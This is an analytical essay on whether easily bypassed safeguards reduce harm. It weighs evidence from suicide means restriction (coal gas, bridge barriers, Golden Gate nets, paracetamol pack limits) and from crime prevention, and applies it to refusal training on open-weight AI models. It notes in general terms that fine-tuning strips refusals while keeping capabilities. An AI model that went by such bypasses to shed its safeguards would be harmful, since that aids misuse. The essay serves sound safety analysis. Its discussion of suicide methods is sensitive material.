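# Do easily bypassed safeguards reduce harm? Evidence from suicide prevention and crime prevention, and what it says about refusal training on open-weight AI models

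## The argument from small obstacles to refusal training

Refusal training teaches an AI model to decline requests its developer judges harmful, such as a request for help with a poison or a computer virus. It changes how the model responds but does not remove the knowledge and skill it would need to answer. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can also screen what users send and close their accounts. The developer loses these other protections with an open-weight model, because it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model, change it and pass it on. Stephen Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download from the internet.

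Anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove its refusals, usually with a little further training (fine-tuning). The resulting model, which its makers tend to call "uncensored" or "abliterated", keeps its underlying abilities. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between what a model will produce with its refusals in place and what it can produce without them. The gap widens as models get larger, because larger models are more capable of dangerous tasks.

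*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay published by Astral Codex Ten in the summer of 2026, also estimates that open-weight models are only about six months behind the best closed ones and predicts that the gap will stay that size. The essay describes misuse by people, such as hacking and bioterrorism, as a more troubling risk of open weights than the models themselves taking over.

One argument for training refusals into an open-weight model, even though users can remove them, draws on suicide prevention and crime prevention. Researchers in both fields have long studied obstacles that people could get around.

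### Where the argument comes from

Means restriction aims to prevent suicide by making a method less available or less deadly. In the best-known early evidence for it, Kreitman (1976) reported that suicide in England and Wales had fallen after household gas stopped being poisonous. Many people would have predicted substitution, in which someone who finds one method blocked switches to another, because other methods were still available and suicide seems to be a settled decision.

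Situational crime prevention applies a similar idea to offenders. The criminologist Ronald Clarke set out the case for it in 1980: change the setting in which people commit a crime, and leave the offender's character alone. Clarke later studied what happened to obscene telephone calls in New Jersey when the telephone company introduced Caller-ID. A caller could still dial any number he liked, but he now ran a risk that the person who answered would identify him. By 1992 Clarke had a list of 12 such techniques. Later versions of the list are longer and sort the techniques under five aims:

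- raising the effort of a crime, as a lock does
- raising the risk, as Caller-ID does
- cutting the reward, for instance by marking goods so that a thief cannot sell them
- reducing provocation, for instance by keeping rival football crowds apart
- removing excuses, for instance by posting the rule where nobody can claim to have missed it

The standing objection is displacement, the move to another place, target or time when somebody protects the first. The psychologist David Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, stretches the worry to other kinds of crime as well: the thief whom a car alarm defeats might start mugging people. Lester considers displacement hard to demonstrate and equally hard to rule out. (Protection can also spill over the other way, so that harm falls at places or targets that nobody protected. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits.)

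To find an answer, Clarke began in the mid-1980s to study whether limiting access to lethal methods lowered the overall suicide rate. In 1988, he and Pat Mayhew extended the reasoning to crime. If opportunity helps determine whether people kill themselves at all, they wrote, "the same is likely to be true of crime", since most crime seems less deeply motivated. They had therefore applied the argument from small obstacles to a second field well before anyone applied it to AI. But when Lester reviewed a decade of his own group's studies, he found clearer evidence that limiting access to a method prevented deaths for suicide than for homicide. He also found some switching of method, again more clearly for suicide.

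Almost none of this evidence comes from experiments. Lester points out that a proper test of Caller-ID would have required giving it to a random half of the American states and withholding it from the rest. Researchers instead study changes in law or technology as they occur. A common design is the interrupted time series, which compares what happened after a change with a projection of the earlier trend. It works well when the change is sharp and nothing else changes at the same time.

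### The premises

Applied to open-weight models, the argument runs as follows.

1. Small obstacles have reduced harm in other fields, although people could get round them.
2. Refusal training on an open-weight model is an obstacle of this kind.
3. Would-be misusers of AI resemble the people whom those obstacles stopped.
4. Therefore refusal training on open-weight models reduces harm.

This is an argument by analogy, though its advocates usually state it more loosely. The evidence from other fields can show at most that some obstacles worked, so the argument depends heavily on refusal training being like those obstacles rather than the ones that failed to stop people.

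The successful obstacles supposedly all add friction, meaning time, effort, skill or discomfort, without making the act impossible. How much friction a refusal adds depends on the bypass, the way a person gets what the safeguard was meant to withhold. After a refusal, someone might reword the request, fine-tune the refusals away, download a copy that somebody else has stripped of them, or switch to a model that never had them. Fine-tuning takes some skill and equipment, while rewording takes neither. Coverage, the share of available models that carry the safeguard, also matters, because a refusal from one model adds little friction if the next one answers.

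The claim about people depends on a distinction between casual and persistent misusers. A casual misuser would do harm if it were easy but gives up at a small obstacle, while a persistent misuser will spend time, money or skill to get past it. The argument requires only that casual misusers account for a good part of the harm.

"Harm" in the conclusion can mean the number of harmful acts or the total damage they do. If a few catastrophes would account for nearly all the damage, a safeguard could stop most harmful acts and still barely reduce the total. Much of the public disagreement on this question comes from people using the word in different senses.

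### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

The security writer Daniel Miessler makes a popular version of this argument in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?* (2026). He writes that people can get handguns and fentanyl all over the world, but grocery stores still don't stock them beside the snacks because society wants some friction between a destructive impulse and the act. He wants the same friction in ChatGPT, Claude and the most popular open models. When someone asks for help with self-harm, killing a spouse or planning terrorism, he thinks the model should decline and then ask the person what is going on. Miessler grants that models without such limits will exist, but he is concerned with what billions of people encounter by default.

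He wants open models to be as good as any closed model, and he accepts that some rich people and some governments would like to use safety as a pretext for control. He offers no data and calls the matter common sense.

In a more detailed 2026 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate, Nina Panickssery, who posts as Nina Rimsky, argued that developers should build corrigible models, which follow and accept correction from the people entitled to instruct them, and should not try to give models moral values of their own. She thought controls around the model, such as restricting who has full access to its inputs, could deal with catastrophic misuse. A commenter objected that such controls need somebody in charge of the deployment, whereas users can always run open models on their own machines. The commenter guessed that open models already process more than 50 trillion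 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and thought the values trained into these models are the main protection against their misuse. The commenter granted that fine-tuning can remove refusals, but called this "a lot of friction that most people don't bother with".

Panickssery asked which risks this friction was supposed to reduce. She compared a model that refuses with an obedient model released with a classifier, a separate program that screens inputs and outputs. A motivated person can defeat either. She conceded that the "everyday lazy person" would have an easier time with the obedient model, but she doubted that such a person poses much of a risk. She would probably consider any extra harm minor compared with the benefit of AI that serves people with very different preferences and goals.

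The reply to her was that refusals are like a locked front door, which substantially reduces crime even though a motivated criminal can climb through a window. According to the reply, most people who want to do harm are not very motivated, and most of those who attempt mass-casualty attacks are incompetent and put in little effort. So even if refusals fail to prevent catastrophic misuse, they would probably prevent the majority of potential harm. The reply also included the claim that a classifier is far easier to remove than refusals are. That is plausible for a model that someone runs at home, since the user can leave out the classifier, which is a separate program, while removing refusals requires altering the model's weights.

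The commenter offered all of this as a guess and listed reasons to doubt it in the same comment. If every company that hosts open models added classifiers, that alone would add a lot of friction to misuse, and refusals would matter less. Good models will probably run on a laptop within a couple of years, beyond the reach of any host's classifiers. And people can easily share models with the refusals already removed. The commenter concluded that it was "difficult to say how this all shakes out" and claimed only that refusals and classifiers are not equivalent on open models.

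Panickssery then said the disagreement was mainly about values. She acknowledged the trade-off, but she cares less about the non-catastrophic harm than about the benefits of corrigible AI. The two sides are closer on the facts than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both expect refusals to hinder casual misusers but not to stop persistent ones. They have not settled whether most would-be mass killers are incompetent and half-hearted, as the commenter claimed. If they are, then some people who aim at catastrophe are casual misusers, and the harm that refusals prevent might not all be minor. Neither side produced evidence on this.

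Other doubters have less confidence in any safeguard released with the weights. Another remark in the thread was that governments or developers will have to restrict the spread of open models before they become truly dangerous, since fine-tuning can undo good values as easily as anything else. The newsletter writer Zvi gave a section of *AI #176 Part 2* the heading "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Casper is more hopeful. He argues in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that developers have methods that can meaningfully reduce the risks. His claim is about safeguards on open-weight models in general and does not depend on refusals.

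### Four kinds of safeguard

A locked door, a store aisle without handguns and a non-poisonous gas supply work differently, though people in this debate cite them as examples of the same thing. Evidence for one is weak evidence for another until somebody shows that the same mechanism applies to both.

**Removing the means.** When a gas supply stops being poisonous, the change reaches every household on it, and no resident can reverse it. A person who would have used the gas has to find another method or abandon the attempt. Removal can also be partial. The United States began to impose emission controls on cars in 1968, which made exhaust fumes much less toxic. Poisoning therefore took longer, which left more time for someone to intervene or for the person to reconsider. Lester and Clarke found that suicides by this method levelled off in the United States, while they rose dramatically in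 England and Wales, which had no such controls. This case is closer to the AI one than household gas is, because older cars stayed on the road for years and an owner could defeat the controls on a newer one.

**Closing a site**, for example by putting a barrier on a bridge, leaves the method as deadly as before and other bridges open. Whether it saves lives depends on how much that particular place mattered to the people who went there. Miessler's convenience aisle example roughly fits here, since the handgun is still for sale in another shop.

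Locks, permits and smaller packs of medicine add effort without making anything unavailable, so they can only work if they obstruct the route people actually take. Lester and Murrell ranked 48 American states by the strictness of their handgun laws in 1968 and found lower rates of firearm suicide where the laws were stricter. Limits on buying and selling handguns accounted for most of that association. Limits on carrying them had no relation to firearm suicide, which makes sense if, as Lester notes, these deaths usually happen at home. A comparison between states cannot prove that the laws prevented suicides, but if they did, we would expect limits on buying to matter more than limits on carrying.

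**Interrupting with a message.** A warning on a screen may take only one click to dismiss, so effort can hardly explain any effect it has. It must work by changing the person's attention or judgement. They might stop to think, learn that the act is illegal, or see an offer of help and take it. Miessler wants a chatbot to refuse and then ask what is wrong, which is largely a safeguard of this kind.

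Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it does not remove the means. It puts a message in front of everyone who asks and adds effort for those who want the answer anyway. That effort varies enormously between people, because some would have to fine-tune the model themselves, which is technical work, while others know where to download a copy with the refusals already removed.

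## Removing a method or closing a site: coal gas and bridges

In 1958 about half of the people who died by suicide in England and Wales used household gas, which then came from coal and contained carbon monoxide. Over the next two decades the gas industry removed the carbon monoxide and eventually switched to natural gas. Total suicides fell, although every other method was still available. A bridge barrier is a smaller restriction that also leaves alternatives, because it closes one site in a city that has many others.

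### Why losing one method can save a life

Many suicidal crises are short. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) note in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* that many attempts are impulsive and that people are often discouraged when their preferred method is unavailable. A person who has no method in the house at the worst moment has to think of something else. Even a short delay may be long enough for the impulse to pass or for someone to come home.

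The best-known support for this comes from the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. In 1978 Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping there. Newser's *Golden Gate Bridge's Suicide Nets 'Working as Intended'* cites a past study, apparently this one, in which almost none of those deterred later died by suicide. This is evidence against the belief that anyone who is stopped will soon die some other way. But the people in Seiden's study had met someone who intervened and might have got them help, which may not happen when a person only finds that a method is unavailable.

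People also tend to have a preferred method. According to Lester, many people asked how they would end their lives said they would consider only one method. He and Clarke listed factors that might affect this choice, including familiarity, the courage needed and the distress to others. A person who has come to accept one method may still find the others unacceptable.

How much people switch to other methods seems to depend on which method is restricted. In Lester's own studies, tighter access to firearms was associated with more suicides by other methods in 12 of 19 analyses, compared with two of 12 for gas, car exhaust and medicines. Lester suggests that people who would choose a firearm may find other methods easier to accept, and his surveys of people who were not suicidal are consistent with this. He also suggests that the difference may arise because the firearm studies mostly compared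 places with more and fewer guns, while the gas studies followed the near-disappearance of a method.

Finally, the alternative may be less deadly. *Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier*, written before the Golden Gate Bridge had one, used evidence that jumps from other structures are much less often fatal. It also assumed that 12 to 13 percent of survivors would later die by suicide. Starting from about 30 deaths a year at the bridge, it estimated that a barrier would save roughly 286 lives over 20 years. On those figures, a barrier would prevent nearly half of the deaths even if everyone it stopped went to another structure. The same reasoning would count against a restriction that pushed people towards a deadlier method.

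Any of these mechanisms can fail. A short delay will not stop someone who has planned for months, and a person who finds an equally deadly alternative acceptable may use it. The net effect depends on how many people switch methods and how often the replacement is fatal, so most of the debate over the gas studies has been about switching.

### The fall in England and Wales

In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) examined suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 in England and Wales and in Scotland. Suicide by domestic gas fell markedly in every age and sex group as the gas's carbon monoxide content fell. Kreitman considered whether a new international system for classifying deaths could have produced the decline, and he also looked at deaths recorded as accidents. He concluded that the reduction in carbon monoxide probably caused the decline, and that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary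 agencies could have produced such changes.

He also found that suicide by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups, and he described the trend in certain groups as "compensatory". Accounts of the British decline often omit this finding. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, for example, presents the decline as having occurred without compensatory increases in other methods.

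*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reported that annual suicides in England and Wales fell 35 percent, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept increasing in most other European countries. Lester quotes their figures for a longer period, in which gas accounted for 2,637 of 5,298 suicides in 1958 and eight of 3,944 in 1977. Over the same years, suicides by all other methods rose from 2,661 to 3,936. That increase is almost half the size of the fall in gas deaths, so on a first reading, about half of the people who would have used gas might have switched to another method.

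The timing makes that reading unlikely. Gas accounted for 40 percent of suicides in 1963, which leaves about 3,430 deaths by other methods that year. Deaths by other methods had therefore risen by about 770 since 1958, while gas deaths had fallen by only about 350. Between 1963 and 1975, gas deaths fell from about 2,300 a year to almost none, and annual deaths by other methods rose by fewer than 300. If switching had driven the increase, most of it should have come in the later period. Some people could still have switched methods after 1963 without it showing in these totals, if the underlying tendency to suicide was falling for other reasons.

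Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, pointed out that the United Kingdom's suicide rate fell between 1962 and 1971 while unemployment rose, contrary to both earlier British experience and the recent pattern in other developed countries. They suggested that the change in the gas supply explained the anomaly. When they excluded gas deaths, suicide and unemployment rose and fell together, with a correlation of +0.88 for 1955 to 1980 and +0.70 for 1964 to 1974, where +1 is a perfect positive correlation.

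On this account, rising unemployment might explain some of the increase in suicides by other methods that looks like switching. But the correlations cannot separate the two explanations, because unemployment was rising in the same years that toxic gas was disappearing. Two series that both rise over time will correlate whatever the cause. Kreitman and Platt thought the link between unemployment and suicide was complex and probably largely indirect.

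A later reanalysis, *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000), examined each method separately between 1950 and 1975 and found that the shift to other methods differed by age and sex. Among women and younger men, a rise in fatal drug overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths, though no other method increased straight away. Among older men, overdose deaths rose only slightly and suicides by every other method fell.

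Doctors prescribed sedatives and antidepressants to older men more often than to younger men, yet older men mostly did not switch to the drugs they had at home, which is odd if availability is all that matters. Gunnell and colleagues concluded that the effect of removing a method depends on how popular it was and on whether people have another they find acceptable. The general fall in suicide among older men also suggests that something besides gas was improving for them, so their figures probably overstate the effect of the change in gas. There is fairly good evidence of partial switching among women and younger men.

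### What happened in other countries

Suicide did not fall nearly as much in Scotland as in England and Wales, and it rose in the Netherlands, which would be surprising if removing gas prevented suicides. *Crime as Opportunity* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1989) compared all three. Clarke and Mayhew took a rise in self-poisoning with solids or liquids as a sign that people had switched methods, because they expected most people who switched to choose that one. They treated a general rise in all other methods as unrelated to the change in gas. They concluded that suicide had been increasing in Scotland and the Netherlands anyway, and that this increase masked the benefit of safer gas.

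They admitted that their evidence did not refute the alternative explanation that people had switched methods. A year earlier, they had presented the English figures as the clearest demonstration so far that blocking opportunities does not cause displacement, even for deeply motivated acts. The comparison with other countries supports a weaker claim. Lester later reanalysed both cases and found evidence of switching in the Netherlands but no apparent evidence of it in Scotland.

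The number of suicides by gas limits how much switching could have added to suicides by other methods. In Belgium, for example, gas accounted for about 4 percent of suicides, so even if all of those people had switched and died, suicides by other methods would have risen by only about 5 percent. The table shows this limit for the rates that Lim and colleagues collected.

| Place | Gas as a share of suicides beforehand | Rise in other methods if everyone had switched | Actual change in other methods |
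|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 46% | 86% | +57% |
| England and Wales | 43% | 76% | +28% |
| Netherlands | 21% | 27% | +66% |
| Switzerland | 16% | 19% | −11% |
| Australia | 13% | 15% | +28% |
| West Germany | 12% | 13% | +26% |
| Japan | 8% | 8% | +25% |
| United States | 6% | 7% | −1% |
| Belgium | 4% | 5% | +39% |

The figures are rough, because the studies cover different years and the last column compares single points before and after the change. But in the Netherlands, Australia, West Germany, Japan and Belgium, suicides by other methods rose by far more than switching could explain. Something else must have been pushing suicide up there, as Clarke and Mayhew argued for the Netherlands. Some people may still have switched, but the overall rise is poor evidence that they did. In Scotland, switching could account for the whole increase, though the increase was too small to replace all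 the gas deaths.

Lim and colleagues tested for switching more formally across 29 restrictions on gases, pesticides and medicines. They plotted the change in suicides by the restricted poison against the change in suicides by all other methods. If every prevented death had been replaced by a suicide using another method, the fitted line would have had a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14.

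They took this to mean that the changes in other methods were coincidental.

The comparison does not account for earlier trends, and only four of the 62 studies in the review used an interrupted time series. The result is good evidence against complete switching on average, but it cannot rule out the partial switching that Gunnell and colleagues found among women and younger men.

The arrival of a new method allows the reverse test. If people merely choose among methods, a new one should reduce deaths by the others and leave the total unchanged. *Suicide epidemics* examined periods when suicide by gas was spreading. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, the rate of suicide by gas rose by 7.4 per 100,000 while the rate by all other methods fell by only 0.9, so the total rose by 6.5. Between 1975 and 1992, when the gas was car exhaust, men's total rate also rose, and the rate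 by other methods again fell by 0.9.

The same study found one exception, among women between 1975 and 1992. Gas deaths were so rare among them that the increase was tiny, while suicides by other methods fell by more than half, so their total rate fell. The Great Depression might account for part of the rise between the wars. But *Suicide in England and Wales 1861-2007* covered the whole period after domestic gas arrived in the late nineteenth century, and it also found no evidence that the rise in gas suicides brought a decline in other methods. This is some of the better evidence that the availability of a method affects the number of suicides as well as the method used.

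### Where people did switch

Lester (1990), in *The effects of detoxification of domestic gas on suicide*, studied the United States from 1950 to 1960, when the gas supply became safer but car ownership, which gave people another source of carbon monoxide, rose. Suicide by domestic gas fell, while suicide by car exhaust rose. He found displacement from gas to car exhaust among men but not among women.

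The study does not establish why the sexes differed. Men might have had more access to cars, or found the new method easier to accept. The results do show that making gas at home safer may prevent fewer suicides when a close substitute is becoming common. Gas had accounted for only about 6 percent of American suicides, and the total rate was almost the same in 1970 as in 1950.

Car exhaust later became less toxic. From 1993 new cars in England and Wales had to have catalytic converters, which remove most of the carbon monoxide. *Changes in rates of suicide by car exhaust asphyxiation* (2001) used national statistics from 1987 to 1998 and found that suicides by this method fell in every age and sex group, especially after 1993. The suicide rate for the whole population fell too. Among young men and young women, however, the overall rate did not change, because suicide by hanging increased.

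Lim and colleagues' review reports that the rate of suicide by car exhaust fell by 58 percent between 1992 and 1998, while the overall suicide rate fell by 8 percent. The increase in suicides by other methods was about two-fifths as large as the fall in exhaust deaths. In Scotland, exhaust deaths fell by 73 percent between 1992 and 2003, but the overall suicide rate was the same at the end of that period as at the start.

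Converters cannot explain the whole decline in exhaust deaths, because only about a third of British cars had one by 1997. The unchanged total among young people also does not prove that another method replaced exhaust gas one for one, because their suicide rates had been climbing for two decades. *Suicide rates in young men in England and Wales* found that the rate peaked in 1990 among those aged 15 to 24 and in 1998 among those aged 25 to 34, then declined steadily. The converter study ended just as the older group's rate began to fall. Even so, its finding about young people is the clearest warning in this literature that deaths by one method can fall sharply while a group's total stays the same.

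Coverage probably explains some of the difference between cars and household gas. Lim and colleagues point out that the change in gas reached every home on the supply fairly quickly, while catalytic converters reached only new cars. In Australia, suicides by car exhaust rose by about a third in the ten years after converters arrived. In Japan, where exhaust was still dangerous under the 1975 emission rules, these suicides doubled as more people bought cars.

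### Removal compared with an obstacle

No resident, however skilled, could make the gas toxic again, so the coal gas case is not evidence about safeguards that people can bypass, such as limits on pack sizes. Its nearest counterpart in AI would be keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data, not training the model to refuse.

Pesticides allow a rough comparison between removing a poison and making it harder to get. South Korea stopped the manufacture and import of a highly toxic weedkiller in 2011 and banned it in 2012. Lim and colleagues report that pesticide suicides fell by 49 percent between 2011 and 2013, and that all suicides fell by 13 percent. Britain instead required buyers of the same weedkiller in concentrated form to hold an occupational licence from 1972. Suicides using the weedkiller rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977.

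Licences sometimes work. Finland introduced one for another pesticide in 1960, and suicides with that pesticide had fallen by about four-fifths by 1973. Across the review, however, pesticide suicides fell more often after bans than after licences. This comparison is rough, because the countries differed in many other ways and the British numbers are small.

The largest numbers come from Sri Lanka, which began banning or restricting pesticides in 1984. One study in the review reported 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996 to 2005 than in the decade before. Lim and colleagues found that restrictions did the most good when a method was both common and very deadly, as pesticides were in Sri Lanka.

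### Barriers on bridges

When a bridge gets a barrier, some people go to another bridge instead. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research which found that suicides by jumping fell by 86 percent at sites with barriers and rose by 44 percent at sites without them. Overall, suicides by jumping fell by 28 percent.

If the three averages describe the same places, about two-fifths of the deaths prevented at the protected sites were offset by additional deaths at other sites. The net figure covers only suicides by jumping, so it doesn't count people who switched to another method.

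Such people are hard to find in the statistics. A sceptical article in The Hospitalist, *Suicide barriers on the Golden Gate Bridge*, notes that many barrier studies found no effect on the region's overall suicide rate. It adds that the studies might miss an effect because jumping and falling account for only 1 to 2 percent of suicides in the United States. Even a barrier that worked perfectly would change the regional total by less than it changes in an ordinary year, so finding no regional effect is weak evidence either way.

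After a barrier went up on Melbourne's West Gate Bridge, suicides by jumping fell across the state of Victoria, including at other bridges. This seems to be a diffusion of benefits rather than displacement. A famous site may attract people partly through its reputation, so closing it could make people less likely to think of jumping, as well as removing an opportunity. That explanation fits the result, but nobody has established it.

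### The Golden Gate nets

The most recent large case is the Golden Gate Bridge, where workers finished installing steel nets below the walkways in January 2024. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025), in *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers*, compared monthly deaths before, during and after the work. They also counted interventions, in which staff or someone else stopped a person who seemed about to jump.

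| Period | Months | Confirmed suicides | Suicides per month | Interventions per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (January 2000 to July 2018) | 223 | 554 | 2.48 | 8.22 |
| During (August 2018 to December 2023) | 65 | 119 | 1.83 | 14.42 |
| After (January to December 2024) | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 11.00 |

Deaths were 26 percent lower during installation than before it, and 73 percent lower afterwards. Eight deaths in one year is a small number, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 73 percent drop runs from 46 to 87 percent. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in* reports four deaths in 2025, none of them in the second half of the year, and 94 interventions. The lower death count makes chance an even less likely explanation for the drop.

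Annual deaths had peaked in 2013 and were already declining before work on the nets began, and Shin and colleagues could not adjust for wider trends in suicide or for the COVID-19 pandemic. Using the 2000 to 2018 average as a baseline might therefore make the nets look somewhat more effective than they are. But a gradual decline seems unlikely to explain the drop from about 22 deaths a year during installation to eight and then four.

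Interventions are harder to interpret. They rose during installation, perhaps because more people came to the bridge in crisis or because staff became more watchful. Shin and colleagues suggest that they later fell because fewer people could have been coming with the intention of jumping. But deaths and interventions together still totaled about 140 in 2024, slightly above the yearly average before installation. In that first year, the nets seem to have affected what happened to people at the bridge more than how many came. By 2025 the total had dropped to 98.

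These counts don't show what happened to the people who did not jump. Shin and colleagues say they could not test whether people died at a nearby site or by another method, and that their study does not address the effect on San Francisco's overall suicide rate. Testing for both would take a register of the place and method of every suicide in the region, such as the one researchers used in Victoria. Thorton McKay, who survived a jump from the bridge, told ABC7 News for *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%* that he thinks people will find other ways to die and that the money could have gone to mental health care. A February 2026 commentary, *The Golden Gate Bridge Net Is Saving Lives*, also raises the question of substitution, which no published study from the Bay Area appears to have answered yet.

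The nets differ from the gas change because a determined person can still get past them. *Surfers Help Rescue Person From Water After Jump From Golden Gate Bridge* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a man who went into the water that November and survived, and notes that nobody expected the barrier to prevent every incident. Shin and colleagues thought it interesting that deaths fell so far even though the nets do not fully close off the drop. They suggest that the prospect of a painful landing on steel deters people, and that the nets spoil the scene a person had imagined. The nets might also give staff more time to reach someone. This case is the closest one here to friction, since the nets leave the act possible and most people still do not go through with it.

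## Adding effort while leaving the means available: paracetamol pack limits

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a common painkiller that can fatally damage the liver in overdose. In September 1998 the British government limited how many tablets a shop could sell in one pack. The drug stayed on sale almost everywhere, and anyone who wanted more could buy another pack at a second shop. Of the restrictions that suicide researchers have studied, this is probably the closest to a safeguard that anyone can bypass.

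The rules capped pack sizes in pharmacies, where there had been no limit, and cut the maximum pack size in other shops by a third. They also covered aspirin, to keep people from switching to it. The legal maximum for a single purchase was about three times the largest pack (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007, *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*). Drug companies and retailers agreed to a stricter limit of one pharmacy pack per purchase, but this was voluntary.

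The main aim of the pack limits was to reduce the stock of painkillers in people's homes (Hawton, Simkin and colleagues, 2004, *UK legislation on analgesic packs*). Patients interviewed after overdoses had often acted on impulse and used tablets already in the house. If suicidal crises are often short, a person who finds fewer tablets at home may take those and survive. Smaller packs can therefore save lives by making overdoses smaller, even if they don't prevent any.

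### Deaths after September 1998

Hawton and colleagues found that suicidal deaths from paracetamol and salicylates (the group of drugs that includes aspirin) in England and Wales fell by 22 percent in the first year after the change (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 32 percent) and stayed lower for the next two years. Deaths from paracetamol alone fell by 29 percent. Over the three years, the researchers estimated that there were 199 fewer deaths from these drugs than expected from earlier figures.

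The hospital data mostly fit the proposed mechanism. Yearly admissions to liver units for paracetamol poisoning fell from 349 to 230, and yearly transplants fell from 32 to about 21. At five general hospitals, the number of people arriving with a paracetamol overdose fell by 15 percent in the first year. In the second and third years, that number was about the same as before the limits, but overdoses larger than the biggest legal pack were 20 percent less common.

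There was some sign of substitution. Overdoses of ibuprofen, which the rules did not cover, rose by 27 percent in the second and third years, although few deaths involved it.

The sales figures are harder to reconcile with the household-stock explanation. The average pack of paracetamol shrank by almost a third, but people bought more packs, and total sales rose from 520 million tablets in 1996–97 to 580 million in 2001–02. Households might still have had fewer tablets at any one time if people bought small packs more often and finished them. National sales figures can't show whether that happened, and none of these studies measured what people kept at home. For aspirin, the number of tablets sold roughly halved, and deaths from salicylates alone fell by 46 percent. That fits the explanation better, but there were few such deaths, and the confidence interval for the fall runs from 8 to 68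 percent.

Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, extended the analysis to the end of 2009. They used an interrupted time series to compare quarterly deaths with a projection of the trend from 1993 to September 1998, counting suicides and deaths of undetermined intent in which paracetamol was the only drug. On average, there were 17 fewer deaths per quarter than projected (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 25). This is a reduction of 43 percent, or 765 deaths (about 400 to 1,100) over eleven and a quarter years.

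That interval does not account for error in the projection. The basic model assumed that the earlier trend would have continued for another decade. When the researchers instead assumed that deaths would not have risen further, the estimated reduction was 35 percent.

The transplant results are less certain:

- Registrations for a liver transplant after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61 percent, or 11 per quarter (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 20). The fall was not statistically significant under the more cautious assumption.
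- Actual transplants fell by three per quarter, but the interval runs from 12 fewer to six more, so there may have been no change.

Later papers sometimes misreport these figures. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a study of Scottish hospital data, gives 61 percent as the reduction in deaths and transplants.

### A fall within a wider fall

Suicide was already becoming less common in England and Wales, where the overall rate fell by 11.8 percent among men and 7.0 percent among women between 1998 and 2001. When a rule takes effect during a general decline, a simple before-and-after comparison counts part of that decline as an effect of the rule. An interrupted time series has the same problem if the general decline began at about the same time as the rule.

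One solution is to find a comparison group that the rules did not affect but other influences did. Morgan and colleagues tried four, using national death records from 1993 to 2004. They confirmed that paracetamol deaths had fallen from a peak of 8.8 per million people in 1997 to 5.3 per million in 2004, with a sudden drop of 2.69 per million when the rules came in. For each year, they divided each comparison group's death rate by the paracetamol death rate. If the rules had reduced only paracetamol deaths, these ratios should have jumped after 1998.

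| Comparison group | Did paracetamol deaths drop more at first? | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | No | The rules also limited aspirin packs |
| Antidepressants | No clear difference | Doctors were increasingly prescribing less toxic ones |
| Paracetamol compounds (tablets that combine it with another drug) | Yes, though compound deaths then declined faster | Some people may also have taken ordinary paracetamol |
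| Suicide without drugs | Yes | Catalytic converters were reducing deaths from car exhaust |

Morgan and colleagues found little evidence that the rules had reduced paracetamol deaths by more than the fall in other poisonings or suicides. Paracetamol deaths might have fallen after the rules came in by coincidence.

Buckley and Gunnell (2007) disagreed in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, and most of the problems in the table come from their reply. They pointed out that a simultaneous fall in aspirin deaths could be further evidence that the rules worked. They also objected that failing to rule out chance does not show that the rules had no effect.

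Their objection about aspirin seems right. Morgan and colleagues' results are also more favourable to the rules than their conclusion suggests, because paracetamol deaths dropped more abruptly than suicides that didn't involve drugs. The main remaining evidence against the rules is the comparison with antidepressants, which is hard to interpret because prescribing changed. Morgan and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was imperfect, partly because antidepressants are prescription-only. But they thought this made the similar trends "even more striking", and suggested that an outside influence, such as unemployment, could have affected all the drug deaths. The study has only 12 yearly figures, which are too few to settle the question.

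The 2013 study allowed for other drugs differently, by adjusting for suicides by all other drug poisoning. These also fell, by 25 percent, but without a sudden drop in 1998, and the adjustment barely changed the paracetamol result. The two studies also counted different deaths. Morgan and colleagues included any death certificate that mentioned paracetamol, even if the person had taken other drugs. Another drug probably caused some of those deaths, and smaller paracetamol packs could not have prevented them. Counting only deaths from paracetamol alone is probably the better test.

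Even so, some of the 43 percent reduction may be part of the wider decline. If paracetamol deaths would otherwise have fallen by 25 percent, as other drug suicides did, they were about 24 percent lower than expected. This calculation is crude, and Hawton and colleagues' adjustment gave a larger effect.

The start date is also unclear, because manufacturers began changing their packs in January 1998, nine months before the law required it. When Hawton and colleagues used January as the start date instead, deaths were still significantly lower afterwards, but the sudden drop disappeared. That drop was one of the best reasons to credit the rules. Phasing in smaller packs could produce a gradual fall in deaths, but so could a general decline that happened to begin in the late 1990s.

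### Scotland and the reviews

The same limits applied in Scotland, but Buckley and Gunnell cite two Scottish studies that found no effect on deaths. Scotland has a much smaller population, so a reduction of a fifth might be hard to distinguish from chance. Still, the Scottish results are a reason to doubt the largest estimates from England and Wales.

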